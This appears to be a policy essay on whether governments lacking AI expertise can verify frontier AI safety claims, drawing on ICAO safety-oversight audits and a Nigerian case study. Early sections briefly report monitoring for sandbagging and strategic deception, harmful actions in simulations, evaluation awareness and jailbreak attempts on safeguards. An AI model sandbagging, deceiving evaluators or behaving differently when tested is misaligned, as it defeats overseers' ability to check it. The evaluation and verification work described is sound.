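# Can states without AI expertise credibly verify safety claims made by frontier developers?

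## What it takes to verify an AI safety claim

Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) publish claims about the safety of their models. A company may claim that a model cannot carry out a serious cyberattack unaided, or that its safeguards withstood a thousand hours of attempts to break them. Verifying such a claim means checking it against evidence that the company does not fully control. A few governments employ specialists who can do part of this work. Most do not, and some of these already use the models in schools and ministries. Can a government without such specialists reach a justified judgement about developers' claims, and if so, whose help does it need?

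In July 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence, a body of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly set up, released what the United Nations (2026) called the first global, independent scientific assessment of AI. Onmanorama (2026) reports that the panel found most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. The panel also found that government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share, according to Citizen Digital's *AI capabilities moving faster than ability to measure and govern them*. The computing power behind the leading systems is also concentrated, with two countries holding roughly 90% of it, according to The Next Web's *UN's first global AI science panel* (2026).

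Rwanda is one of several governments using AI systems they cannot test. In February 2026 it signed a three-year memorandum with Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, to bring AI into its health, education and public sector systems (Anthropic, 2026). Developer teams across government institutions are to use Claude, and an earlier agreement with Anthropic included 2,000 licences for educators. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, runs a national programme with Malta and works with the governments of Estonia and Greece. Sofi (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic is Becoming the Backbone of Rwanda's Government. But Who is Accountable?* that the Rwandan agreement triggered no outside review, parliamentary or multilateral, because no mechanism exists for such deals. The lack of review doesn't show whether Claude is safe in a Rwandan clinic, but an official in Kigali who wants to know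 will have to start from what Anthropic publishes.

Komaitis (2026) worries in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer* that governments may come to depend on the companies they are trying to regulate for the evidence that regulation requires. Political leaders share this worry. In September 2026 the presidents of Kenya, Moldova, Kazakhstan and South Africa, along with the leaders of richer states such as Germany and Singapore, signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of Finland published. They asked, among other things, that countries in all regions have access to expertise and "trusted evaluation".

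### Four kinds of safety claim

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets the cutoff at models no more than a year behind the best. A safety claim is a developer's statement that a model, or the way the company runs it, keeps a named risk below a stated level. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, tends to do, or can be made to do.

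Verifying a safety claim requires some evidence from outside the company that makes it. UN News (2026) notes that many safety assessments come from the companies that build the technology. A government that reads only these assessments learns something, but it has not verified the claims. Brundage and colleagues caution that developers may fail to foresee risks outside their own experience, and that commercial deadlines put pressure on safety teams to narrow a test or sign off early. They also argue that more disclosure would only partly help, because companies have good reason to keep many of the relevant details confidential and because the details mean little to a reader without expertise.

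How hard verification is depends on what the developer has claimed. Some claims concern a model's capabilities, for example that it cannot break into a well-defended company network without human help. To test this, someone has to build a realistic network, give the model suitable tools and enough attempts, and know intrusion well enough to tell an attempt that nearly succeeded from one that had no chance. This requires security specialists and engineers who can get the best performance out of a model, and both are scarce. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) cites a finding by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, that some models complete cybersecurity tasks at the level of professionals with over ten years' experience.

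A model that can do harm may rarely do so, and developers make separate claims about how their models behave. Anthropic reported that monitoring of its model Claude Mythos 5.1 had found no sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on a test) and no long-term strategic deception, though the model was less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. The evidence for such a claim comes from many records of actual use and from staged situations that give the model an opportunity to misbehave. Verifiers need statistical skills and a good sense of what the staged situations leave out. They also have to account for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it may be in a test, which can make its behaviour there a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

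Safety figures depend heavily on the conditions chosen for measuring them. Anthropic put one class of unwanted actions by Mythos 5.1 at fewer than 0.01% of the responses it monitored. Another Anthropic assessment, covered in eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, found severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulation runs with the same model. The figures are compatible because they count different things under different conditions, but a minister who saw only one would be misled.

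Claims about safeguards concern the barriers around a model, such as filters that catch dangerous requests. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its defenders pointed to more than 1,000 hours of outside red-teaming (attacks by invited testers) and rewards for reported flaws. Neither had produced a universal jailbreak, a single trick that defeats the safeguards across the board. Improve the News' *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos AI Model to Public With Safety Guards* reports as a counterpoint that AISI had made progress towards a jailbreak within its first testing window. The evidence for a safeguard claim is a record of who attacked the model, for how long, with what access, and how far they got. A thousand hours of attacks by mediocre testers is weak evidence, so anyone judging the claim needs to know how good the attackers were.

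Another kind of claim is that a company follows its own procedures, for example that it ran every test its published policy requires before it released a model. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, is built on such claims. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains that the law leaves frontier developers to design and disclose their own risk practices and empowers government bodies to verify what the companies say about them. The evidence consists of dated test records, minutes of release decisions and interviews with staff. A competent auditor can check much of it with modest technical help, and nearly every government employs auditors. However, the records are harder to get for a state where the developer has no offices.

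Procedural claims are thus the easiest for a non-expert government to check, but they reveal the least about risk, because a company can faithfully follow a bad procedure. The other claims depend on one another. A developer that admits its model has a dangerous capability will usually argue that its safeguards are adequate, and the strength of that argument then depends on the evidence about them.

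### The claim, the evidence and the verifier

Testing the model is the most direct way for a government to check a claim it doubts, but it takes the most skill. It also requires the developer's consent, even in countries with strong evaluators. Rost notes that AISI cannot compel a company to hand over a model, and eWeek reported that Anthropic had withheld a new model from the institute's pre-release testing. If a developer releases a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) for anyone to download, access is no longer the obstacle, but a government without AI expertise still lacks the skill to test it.

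A verifier can also examine a developer's evidence without testing the model. The Centre for AI Security and Safety at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, did this with the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the technical report in which Anthropic describes the models and their tests. Its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares the card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with others from OpenAI and Google to assess how transparent and verifiable the reporting is. It does not set out to evaluate the models. A reviewer can notice that a test does not match the claim it is meant to support, or that a result reported in last year's card is missing from this year's. But the reviewer may miss a weak test if it is well documented, or false figures if they look plausible.

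The remaining option is to examine whoever checked the claim, much as patients who can't operate judge surgeons by their training and record. For auditors of frontier developers, Brundage and colleagues ask for deep expertise, disclosure of financial ties, standard terms that stop a company from shopping for a friendly auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between industry and auditing. An official can check most of that list without knowing how a model works. Expertise is harder to check because recognising it takes some expertise. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose an "auditor of auditors", a body with power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. States would still have to decide whether to trust that body, but they would have fewer bodies to judge.

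Someone who has tested a model well has grounds for an opinion about it. Establishing that a tester is competent, independent and had enough access gives grounds only for relying on the tester's opinion. This is a weaker position, but it is how governments know most of what they know about bridges and vaccines.

### Credible to whom

In November 2026, six governments, including Bahrain, Canada and France, and ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, signed the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). The declaration, which the Prime Minister of Canada published, commits them to "credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation". Unlike competence and independence, credibility depends on the audience as well as the evaluator, and a government that relies on someone else's verification has at least three audiences to satisfy.

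A state's citizens are one audience for its safety findings. Rost draws from political theory the requirement that people in authority justify their decisions with reasons accessible to those bound by them. A health minister who tells parliament that foreign experts have seen the evidence and are satisfied has given a reason, but a weak one if nobody may know who the experts were or what they saw. Other states may worry about favouritism instead. When two countries hold most of the computing power, a finding from an institute in one of them may look like a favour to a national champion, however sound the work.

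Developers will not give a verifier access unless they believe it will keep their secrets and apply the same standard to their rivals. Brundage and colleagues suggest arrangements familiar from other industries, such as showing certain material on company premises to a few members of the audit team under a strict confidentiality agreement. They would let auditors publish a redacted summary and give the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. For a small state, it matters which regulators receive the full report. If only the developer's home government does, the health ministry in Kigali sees only the public summary.

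### Counting material and judging capability

People often look to nuclear inspection as a precedent, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has called for an "IAEA for AI", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is best known for its safeguards, the inspections it uses to check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Inspectors count centrifuges, measure isotope ratios and look for traces of fissile material. Rost argues that inspectors can do this kind of verification without being as capable as the party they inspect, but that verifying a capability requires them to be. An inspector from a country that has never enriched uranium can weigh a canister of it as accurately as anyone else.

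The result of a capability test depends on the tester. If a model fails to break into a practice network, it may lack the ability, the tester may have given it poor tools or too little time, or the model may have detected the test and held back. As Rost puts it, evaluations can show that a capability is present but cannot prove its absence, which is what a safety claim usually asserts.

Rost's rule is too strong. It often takes less skill to recognise a success than to achieve one, and a non-expert can see that a model has got into a network it was supposed to stay out of. So a weak inspector may be able to show that a safety claim is false, but confirming that one is true is harder and depends heavily on the inspector's skill. Training or hired experts can narrow the gap between a government and a developer. Rost is mainly concerned with a different gap, between people and the model itself,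 which even the best evaluators in London face.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, reports Baker's argument that verification of AI agreements could become manageable if inspectors concentrate on hardware such as chips, which they can count. That could well work for a treaty that limits how much computing power a country uses, but inspectors can't learn from counting chips whether a model deceives its users or whether its filters hold.

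### ICAO and the IAEA

Hatz separates research on international institutions and agreements from research on domestic safety regulation, and the IAEA's work divides the same way. Besides running safeguards, the agency sets safety standards and helps states build and improve the authorities that regulate nuclear plants and radiation sources. These authorities judge whether a reactor's design, staff and operating rules keep the risk of an accident acceptably low, which they cannot determine by measurement alone. A recurring objection in Hatz's review is that software is far harder to monitor than tangible nuclear material. This is a stronger argument against copying safeguards than against copying the safety work, where regulators already have to weigh technical arguments from companies that know more than they do. The safety work is therefore the part of the nuclear record that is relevant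 to AI safety claims. The comparison is limited, though, because an AI model, unlike a reactor, may behave differently when it detects that it is being inspected.

The IAEA is an intergovernmental organisation that advises on and reviews nuclear safety, while national authorities keep control of plant safety and operation. Its main instrument for reviewing regulators is a peer review mission, in which visiting experts from other member states compare a country's system with the agency's standards and recommend changes. The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS)* offers these missions to any state that asks, however developed its nuclear activities are.

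The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) is a United Nations agency with 193 member countries. It dates from 1944, when governments concluded the Convention on International Civil Aviation. A Council of 36 states adopts ICAO's technical standards and attaches them to the Convention as annexes, according to SKYbrary's *International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO)*. ICAO describes applying the standards as "a sovereign regulatory responsibility of state authorities", but it does audit states' capability to oversee aviation safety.

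Some members of ICAO and the IAEA design airliners or reactors, while others have a handful of inspectors and buy everything from abroad. Both organisations leave even the less skilled members responsible for safety. ICAO does not certify aircraft and the IAEA does not license reactors, so a government that has passed an ICAO audit or hosted an IAEA mission must still decide for itself whether to accept a manufacturer's claims.

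## How ICAO audits a government's aviation oversight

ICAO uses its Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme to check whether member governments are equipped to make such decisions. It launched the programme in 1999, after accidents had risen in the late 1980s and 1990s. In January 2013, after a two-year transition, ICAO added continuous monitoring to its periodic audits. It now collects information about states between visits to help decide which ones to visit next. By the start of 2025, ICAO had carried out audit activities in all but six of its member states.

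The programme audits governments, and ICAO stresses that it does not directly audit airlines, airports or other aviation businesses. Its auditors ask the national authority for records showing that the authority's inspectors oversee an airline properly; they don't examine the airline's engines. An equivalent audit for AI would check whether a ministry has the legal power to demand a developer's test records and employs people who can understand them, but would not test the model.

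### The eight critical elements

ICAO divides a state's oversight system into eight critical elements, which ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme* sets out in full. Five of them cover what a state has to establish:

1. Primary legislation, meaning an aviation law that, among other things, gives inspectors access to aircraft, facilities and records.
2. Operating regulations that turn the law into detailed requirements consistent with the annexes to the Convention.
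3. An authority with defined functions, enough qualified staff and enough money. ICAO also recommends pay and conditions that will keep those staff.
4. Qualified technical personnel, with minimum qualifications and both initial and recurrent training.
5. Technical guidance, tools and safety-critical information for inspectors, along with guidance for the industry.

The other three cover what the state does with this system:

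6. Licensing and certification: the state checks that people and companies meet the requirements before it lets them operate.
7. Surveillance: the state goes on checking them through inspections and audits. It also watches anyone to whom it has delegated oversight tasks.
8. Resolution of safety issues: the state tracks each problem until someone fixes it, and uses enforcement if necessary.

A government can borrow much of what the first two elements require. ICAO found that legislation had improved in states that had adapted or adopted regulations from other sources, although 35% of those states lacked a full process for keeping the rules up to date. Surveillance is harder to borrow because inspectors have to visit airlines and airports year after year.

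ICAO also divides aviation into eight audit areas: legislation, organisation, personnel licensing and training, aircraft operations, airworthiness, accident and incident investigation, air navigation services, and aerodromes and ground aids. Each protocol question, the standard item of an audit, belongs to one element and one area. The airworthiness questions cover, for example, how the authority trains its inspectors (element 4) and how it monitors maintenance companies (element 7). The 2020 edition had 790 questions, and a revised edition applies to activities that start after 1 July 2025.

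Auditors mark a question "not applicable" if it concerns something the state doesn't do, such as designing or manufacturing aircraft. A country that imports all its airliners therefore loses no marks for not overseeing aircraft design. A similar rule would matter for AI, because most governments will only oversee the use of models built elsewhere.

### One audit, step by step

ICAO chooses which states to visit by weighing their previous results, the amount of aviation they have and their progress on known problems. States can also ask for a visit. Each state has signed a memorandum of understanding with ICAO that obliges it to answer mandatory information requests. Governments postponed ten visits between 2022 and 2024, according to ICAO's records. ICAO can now respond to a postponement with a mandatory information request and, where appropriate, a formal safety warning to other states.

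Before the auditors arrive, the state assesses itself on ICAO's online platform by completing a questionnaire about its aviation activities and a checklist comparing its rules with the international standards. ICAO uses these answers to prepare the audit and set its scope but does not validate them, so the auditors have to find their evidence elsewhere.

A full audit usually takes about two weeks on site. The auditors look for what ICAO calls objective evidence, meaning verifiable information showing that a documented system exists and produces the desired results. For a question about surveillance, that might be an inspection schedule, completed inspection reports and letters ordering repairs. Where the security situation rules out a visit, ICAO can review documents remotely, but this review alone doesn't produce a score.

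If the auditors can't obtain sufficient evidence that the state complies, they issue a finding. Each finding concerns one protocol question, which then counts as "not satisfactory". The burden of proof is on the state, so the auditors don't have to show that poor oversight has put anyone in danger. This rule helps a verifier who knows less than the party under review, but as in any review of records, the verifier can still accept evidence that is convincing but wrong.

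The state responds to ICAO's findings with a corrective action plan, which sets out how it will remove the cause of each deficiency. Even a good plan doesn't raise the state's score. ICAO closes a finding only after verifying evidence that the state has resolved every deficiency listed in it.

ICAO verifies some corrections through an ICAO Coordinated Validation Mission, a follow-up visit to collect evidence that the state has done what it planned. Staff at ICAO's headquarters in Montreal then validate that evidence. ICAO validates other corrections off site, mainly those concerning legislation, regulations, policies and procedures, which specialists can judge from documents. A state can therefore have a corrected regulation accepted without a visit, but ICAO generally needs a mission to verify that the state has fixed gaps in its inspections.

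### Who the auditors are

ICAO doesn't employ enough specialists to run the programme alone, so it asks member states to nominate experts. At the end of 2024 ICAO had 114 auditors on its roster, some qualified in more than one area. Twenty-nine could audit air navigation services, but only 14 could audit accident investigation. Seventy-seven of the 114 were aged 50 or over.

Some experts join for a single audit and others for longer. Experts on long-term secondment have come from Canada, China, the Dominican Republic, France, South Korea, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, the United States and the European Union's aviation safety agency. New auditors take an online course and an instructor-led preparation course, then show they are competent on a real audit under supervision. Team leaders report on how they perform, and a technical review provides a second check.

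ICAO's expertise thus comes largely from the kind of national authority it audits. The standard questions limit how far an auditor can favour a friendly government or punish a rival, and ICAO cites consistency and fairness as reasons for using them. But the questions can't give an auditor the experience needed to recognise a poor inspection report. ICAO can draw on many authorities that employ working inspectors, while a similar programme for AI would have to recruit from the few governments that test frontier models today.

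### Significant Safety Concerns

Some deficiencies are too dangerous to wait for a corrective action plan. ICAO declares a Significant Safety Concern when a state lets the holder of a licence, certificate or other approval keep using it without meeting the minimum requirements, creating an immediate risk to international aviation. Letting an airline fly abroad without the required maintenance arrangements could qualify. A weak training plan for inspectors normally would not, though it would still lower the state's audit score.

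ICAO may identify a concern during an audit or validation mission, or through a mandatory information request. It sends the full technical details to the state's aviation authority and makes them available to all other member states, which decide how to respond, including whether to restrict the state's airlines. The state must act immediately on the risk and report regularly on its progress.

ICAO cautions that a concern means the government isn't providing sufficient oversight, not necessarily that a particular aircraft or airline is unsafe. It refers travellers asking about a specific airline to advisories from national and regional authorities. A concern is useful mainly to other regulators, who can read the technical details and act on them.

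### How ICAO calculates the score

ICAO sums up an audit in a figure called effective implementation (EI):

EI (%) = (satisfactory protocol questions ÷ applicable protocol questions) × 100

ICAO calculates the score for the whole system, for each critical element and for each audit area. Every question has the same weight in the overall score, so failing an important question lowers it no more than failing a minor one.

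Suppose 700 questions apply to a state, 500 about what it has established and 200 about what it does. The state satisfies 490 of the 700, for a score of 70%. The government then hires lawyers, who close 70 findings about laws and procedures, but it carries out no extra inspections.

| Questions | Applicable | Satisfied before | Score before | Satisfied after | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
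| Establishment (elements 1–5) | 500 | 400 | 80% | 470 | 94% |
| Implementation (elements 6–8) | 200 | 90 | 45% | 90 | 45% |
| Overall | 700 | 490 | 70% | 560 | 80% |

The overall score has risen by ten points, but supervision of the airlines hasn't changed. The improvement may still be worthwhile, since an inspector can't do much without the legal right to enter a hangar. But a minister who wants a better score quickly has good reason to start with the paperwork. ICAO has also seen authorities tailor documents to the audit in air navigation, where they often produce technical guidance that mirrors the protocol questions instead of the procedures and checklists inspectors need to know what to verify and how.

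ICAO shares two further scores with member states that partly address this weakness. One uses only the implementation questions, so in the example it stays at 45% and shows the lack of inspections. The other uses only priority questions, which have a significant impact on operational safety. ICAO tells states with a low priority score to correct the problems urgently, because such a score can indicate a higher risk of a Significant Safety Concern.

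These scores help readers who look them up, but governments and newspapers usually quote the overall figure. The implementation score is also based on the same satisfactory or unsatisfactory marks, so an authority whose inspectors just meet the standard gets the same mark as one whose inspectors are excellent.

### Nigeria, 2023 to 2026

ICAO audited Nigeria from 30 August to 11 September 2023 and gave it a score of 70.12%. Its score in the previous audit, in 2016, was 67.1%, according to the Nigerian newspaper BusinessDay, which also published the 2023 results in detail. Nigeria scored 89.66% on primary legislation and 88.24% on technical guidance, but only 49.7% on licensing and certification, 42.22% on surveillance and 56.76% on resolving safety issues. The gap between the first two scores and the other three resembles the one in the invented example. Scores also ranged from 94% in airworthiness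 to 44% in air navigation services.

The Nigerian Civil Aviation Authority (NCAA) analysed the root causes and drew up corrective action plans, which ICAO validated. The work included training inspectors. The authority's head, Chris Najomo, said that more than 100 had trained in Italy and Dubai, according to allAfrica's *ICAO Begins On-Site Safety Audit, As NCAA Presents Safety Oversight Systems* (2026). Others were training on the job under an agreement with Rwanda's aviation authority. The NCAA had also begun to install software for personnel licensing, but didn't expect it to be fully operational until May 2026, after the validation team had left.

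Nigeria also had outside help. BAGASOO, a regional safety oversight organization, supplied experts before and during the validation mission. ICAO's regional office sent a team beforehand, and the NCAA's *NIGERIA STEPS UP AVIATION SAFETY AS ICAO WACAF ROST ARRIVES* quotes the team's leader, Kebba Lamin Jammeh, as saying that this was an assistance mission and not an audit. Jammeh asked the Nigerian agencies to be open about their problems. The agencies had more reason to be open with a helper than with an examiner, but one part of ICAO was coaching a state that another part was about to assess. Such coaching can improve a state's oversight, but it can also teach the state which documents will satisfy the assessors.

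The validation mission took place from 15 to 22 April 2026. It covered all eight audit areas and included a visit to a regional office, according to the NCAA's *NIGERIA COMMENCES ICAO COORDINATED VALIDATION MISSION TO IMPROVE AVIATION SAFETY OVERSIGHT CAPABILITIES*. Some of the ICAO team worked in Nigeria and others remotely.

On the last day of the audit, the authority announced a score of 91.45%, and Channels TV (2026), a national broadcaster, reported the announcement. The authority's statement, *NIGERIA RECORDS 91.4% IN AVIATION SAFETY RATING AS ICAO CONCLUDES ICVM AUDIT* (NCAA, 2026), acknowledged that ICAO's audit section had not yet validated the results. By November the aviation minister, Festus Keyamo, was using 91.30%. *Nigeria Scores 91.30 Percent in Icao Safety Audit As Keyamo Commends Nama* (allAfrica, 2026) and *Keyamo pushes for 99% ICAO safety rating, tasks NAMA, NCAA* (Omobola,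 2026) both give that figure. If about 700 questions applied to Nigeria, the difference between the two scores is about one question.

The 2023 results suggest that Nigeria could not have raised its score above 91% with paperwork alone. The eight element scores from that year average 69.5%, close to the official 70.12%, so weighting the elements equally is a reasonable rough approximation. On that basis, perfect marks on all five establishment elements, with no change in the other three, would have brought Nigeria to about 81%. To pass 91%, it must also have satisfied ICAO on many questions about certification, surveillance or the resolution of safety issues.

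In the aerodromes area, for example, Nigeria had 53 unsatisfactory questions and a score of 57.5% in 2023, according to the federal airports authority, quoted in allAfrica's *Faan to Keep Momentum After Nigeria's Record Aviation Safety Score* (2026). The preliminary score in April 2026 was 95.16%, which implies that only about six questions remained open. Over the same period, the NCAA finished certifying all five of the country's international airports. Writing better rules wouldn't have been enough, because certification requires the NCAA to examine each airport against its rules.

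The two overall scores may not be strictly comparable, because ICAO revised its protocol questions between the audit and the validation mission and recalculates states' scores after each revision. That may be why the airports authority put Nigeria's starting point at 70.23% rather than 70.12%. An adjustment that small can't account for a rise of 21 points. If the number of applicable questions stayed roughly the same, Nigeria corrected about seven in ten of the deficiencies that had cost it marks.

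Nigeria scored above 90%, but ICAO's team raised a Significant Safety Concern following the validation exercise, as Omobola reports. Nigeria has since closed the concern. The overall score averages hundreds of answers, so one dangerous failure barely changes it. Anyone relying on ICAO's verdict has to check separately for open concerns.

Keyamo announced the April result by saying that all aviation agencies and airlines had been audited and certified safe, according to Arise News. ICAO had examined evidence about the government's oversight and had not certified any airline, so the score does not show which of two Nigerian airlines is safer. Similarly, a minister whose AI oversight office had passed an international review could easily be tempted to tell the public that the models themselves had passed.

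The condition of the country's equipment is also a separate matter. In November 2026 the president of the air traffic controllers' association, Edino Ilemona Amos, warned that members might withdraw their services. EconoTimes' *BusinessDay Reports Nigerian Air Traffic Controllers May Consider Service Withdrawal* (2026) lists his complaints, including failing radio frequencies and a loss of surveillance on the route between Lagos and Abuja. The association wanted investment, so it had a reason to stress the faults. However, the head of the Nigerian Airspace Management Agency, which runs the system, had told lawmakers in August that the radar network urgently needed renewal. He too was asking for money, but the two sides agreed about the equipment.

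It is also uncertain how long the improvement will last. In October, aviation workers alleged that the NCAA had failed to carry out approved staff training (Babalola, 2026, *Safety Concerns Grow As NCAA Halts Critical Training For Aviation Workers*). The allegation doesn't establish that inspectors have lost any skills, but it concerns qualified technical personnel, one of Nigeria's weaker elements in 2023, with a score of 60.98%. Inspectors need recurrent training long after a validation team has left.

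Keyamo now wants a score of at least 99%, and has asked the airspace agency to work with the NCAA on the outstanding questions about air navigation services. Resolving these would give ICAO evidence that the NCAA supervises the agency properly, but the agency would still have to replace its radar.

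## What aviation audits have changed and what they missed

Nigeria's EI rose by about 21 points in less than three years, while the global average rose by about six points in ten years, from 62.47% in 2014 to 68.67% in 2024, according to ICAO. The global figures cover the 159 states that had taken part in at least one activity under continuous monitoring. The average state therefore still fails almost a third of the questions that apply to it.

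| Critical element | 2014 (%) | 2024 (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Legislation | 73.9 | 78.3 | +4.4 |
| 2. Operating regulations | 65.8 | 74.9 | +9.1 |
| 3. Authority, staff and money | 60.8 | 72.6 | +11.8 |
| 4. Qualified technical personnel | 48.5 | 63.2 | +14.7 |
| 5. Technical guidance and tools | 63.8 | 71.7 | +7.9 |
| 6. Licensing and certification | 69.4 | 74.0 | +4.6 |
| 7. Surveillance | 58.6 | 63.1 | +4.5 |
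| 8. Resolution of safety issues | 55.1 | 57.1 | +2.0 |

States have improved more at setting up an oversight system than at using it. Scores rose by an average of 9.6 points on the five elements that cover setting up the system and 3.7 points on the three that cover using it. Resolving safety issues is especially hard, because the authority may have to fine or ground a company that doesn't want to pay for repairs. About 40% of states had no working procedure for increasing penalties against an airline that left faults uncorrected, and almost 60% had no working process for acting on such faults at airports.

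The rise of almost 15 points in qualified personnel is the most encouraging for AI, since most governments lack AI expertise. But this element covers qualifications and training, not whether there are enough inspectors. ICAO reports that 45% of states fail to ensure that their authorities can attract and keep enough qualified people, partly because the industry pays more. It calls the lack of staff the main obstacle to effective oversight. Only 40% of states have a proper training programme for airworthiness inspectors.

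The gap between law and practice is very wide in Western and Central Africa. The region averages 82.6% on legislation, which is above the world average, but 35.7% on resolving safety issues, the lowest of ICAO's seven regions. Both averages have risen since 2014, from 67.9% and 28.5% respectively, and surveillance rose from 34.5% to 48.5%. In the region that covers North America, Central America and the Caribbean, the average for resolving safety issues fell from 64.0% to 56.6%.

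### Falling scores and old ones

ICAO has also compared successive audits of the same state. Scores rose in 50 cases, by an average of 20.8 points, and fell in 39, by an average of 15.3. Across all 89 cases, the average gain was 4.9 points. ICAO infers that states tend to improve with every new audit. That is a generous reading, since 44% of the repeat audits produced a lower score, and 21 of them showed a drop of 15 points or more.

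Some of the changes in scores come from changes in the questions. Asian Aviation's *CAAT* reports that Thailand's score dropped from 66.08% to 61.60% in January 2022 only because ICAO switched to a new set. A revision like that could explain many small changes, but hardly a fall of 15 points. Since ICAO chooses states partly by risk, the repeat audits may also overrepresent states in trouble. Even so, the falls suggest that within a few years an authority can lose much of what it has built up.

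ICAO has never audited Dominica, Kiribati, Somalia, South Sudan, Tuvalu or Yemen, and it has judged Afghanistan and Iraq only from documents. Several of these countries have been through war and others are tiny, so their aviation authorities are probably weaker than most. Including them all would probably make the global average slightly worse.

The programme is also struggling to keep up. ICAO's audit newsletter, *Insight* (2026), lists 20 activities and seven postponements for 2025, compared with ten postponements over the previous three years combined. ICAO identified 2,862 findings that year and closed 985. States need time to correct problems, so some gap is expected, but the number of open findings grew by almost 1,900. ICAO can also cause delays. In 2019 it could not check Thailand's corrections in accident investigation because it was short of experts in that field, Asian Aviation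 reports.

A state's audit score can remain public for years after the visit that produced it. Serkan Simitcioglu, who took charge of ICAO's monitoring and oversight work in 2026, sees a clear need to explore time limits for old results, though ICAO has made no decision. A study group on the future of the programme is due to meet until May 2027. Results from audits of AI oversight would need short time limits from the start, because developers replace their leading models within months and an office that could assess one generation may be unable to assess the next.

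### Do higher scores mean fewer accidents?

ICAO's own evidence that the programme saves lives is a chart of fatal accidents from 1975 to 2024. One line shows the actual number of accidents. The other shows an estimate of how many there would have been, given each year's traffic, at the lowest accident rate recorded between 1975 and 1999. The actual number has trended downwards, even though traffic has grown.

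Using the lowest earlier rate is cautious, since a typical rate would have made the projection higher and the improvement look bigger. But the projection assumes that without audits, flying would never have become safer than it was in the best year before 2000. ICAO acknowledges that better technology and governments' and airlines' own safety measures also contributed over the same period. The chart can't be used to separate their effects from those of the audits, because it has no comparison group. ICAO has audited almost every country, and the few it hasn't audited are too unusual to serve as one.

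Comparing countries or regions is more promising. Voss (2007), then head of the Flight Safety Foundation, an independent safety organisation, described an ICAO analysis that found an "extraordinarily strong" relationship between regional accident rates and weaknesses in licensing, surveillance and the resolution of safety problems. However, there are only a handful of regions, and they differ in much besides oversight. ICAO's 2011 report on global aviation safety repeated that EI correlates with accident rates, but it also showed that states with more air traffic tend to score higher. These states are often richer, with newer aircraft and better-equipped airports, so they would probably have fewer accidents per flight whatever their auditors found.

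Tyler Spence, then at Purdue University, tried to allow for such differences in his master's thesis, *International Standardization Compliance in Aviation* (2013), which compared states' compliance with ICAO standards against their fatality rates. Fatality rates fell as compliance rose, and the result was statistically significant regardless of a state's wealth or the size of its commercial aviation. In *International standardization compliance in aviation* (2015), Spence, Fanjoy and colleagues used a negative binomial regression, which suits counts that, like air crash deaths, are often zero and occasionally very large. They also found a relationship between compliance and fatalities, and found that fatality rates were associated with national income and population.

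These are the most direct independent tests, and they favour the view that compliance and safety are correlated. They don't establish that raising a state's score reduces crashes. A capable government may produce both good audit results and safe airports. *Governance and effectiveness in aviation safety oversight* (2026) found that states with more effective governments tend to score higher on ICAO's audits. If so, the EI score partly measures how well a country runs its public services.

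*Flying safe* (Khadivar, Fardnia and Walker, 2025), a larger study, reached a similar result by a different method. It used data on airlines in 70 countries from 1990 to 2016 and controlled for the airlines' financial health. It focused mainly on boards and chief executives, but also found that airlines had better safety records in countries with stricter regulation, stronger law enforcement and better air transport infrastructure. The enforcement finding is relevant because states have improved least on the resolution of safety issues, the element that covers enforcement. But the study does not show that international audits make countries better regulated.

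Any such test must rely on few crashes. The International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, counted eight fatal accidents worldwide in 2022, one in 2023 and seven in 2024 (IATA (2025) puts the five-year average at five). There are more than 190 states, so most have no fatal accident in a given year whether their inspectors are good or bad, and one crash can greatly change a small country's record. Researchers can include more crashes by studying a longer period, but the audits, aircraft and governments change over that time.

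Audits have reached both rich and poor states, but safety has not improved equally. By the end of 2010, ICAO had audited 177 of its 190 members. Yet Flight Safety Foundation's *Moving Up* found, using fatality data from 2008 to 2012, that the least developed countries were falling behind the rest of the world, while those developing fastest were improving. The period is short, but the pattern is consistent with audits mainly helping governments that can afford to act on them.

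Accident investigations provide a different kind of evidence because they look for the causes of particular crashes. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the airline association's safety report for 2017 listed deficient state oversight as a contributing factor in 33% of accidents over five years. Investigators can disagree about what counts as a contributing factor, and poor oversight is easy to find after a crash. Still, such a large share supports the idea that weak authorities let dangerous practices continue.

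A Helios Airways flight from Cyprus crashed in August 2005, killing all 121 people on board. ICAO and two European aviation bodies had already audited the Cypriot aviation authority several times and found deficiencies, but they had no power to make Cyprus fix them. The official *Aircraft Accident Report* noted that nobody had enforced the action plans meant to correct the deficiencies, and it listed the authority's inadequate oversight among the underlying causes.

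### Who acts on a bad result

ICAO can publish what it finds, but it can't fine a government or ground its airlines. In the programme's early years it released only summaries. Now anyone can look up a country's scores on ICAO's website and compare them with another country's or the global average. Publicity may embarrass a minister, but the heavier penalties come from governments that control access to large markets.

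The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has assessed foreign aviation authorities since 1992, according to *FAA Modifies International Aviation Safety Assessment Program*, a summary by the law firm Cozen O'Connor. The FAA assesses countries whose airlines fly to the United States, want to, or sell seats jointly with American airlines. The FAA's *IASA Results Definitions* sets out two ratings. A country is rated Category 1 if FAA inspectors found that its authority licenses and oversees airlines in accordance with ICAO standards, and Category 2 if they found that it does not, for example because the country lacks the necessary laws.

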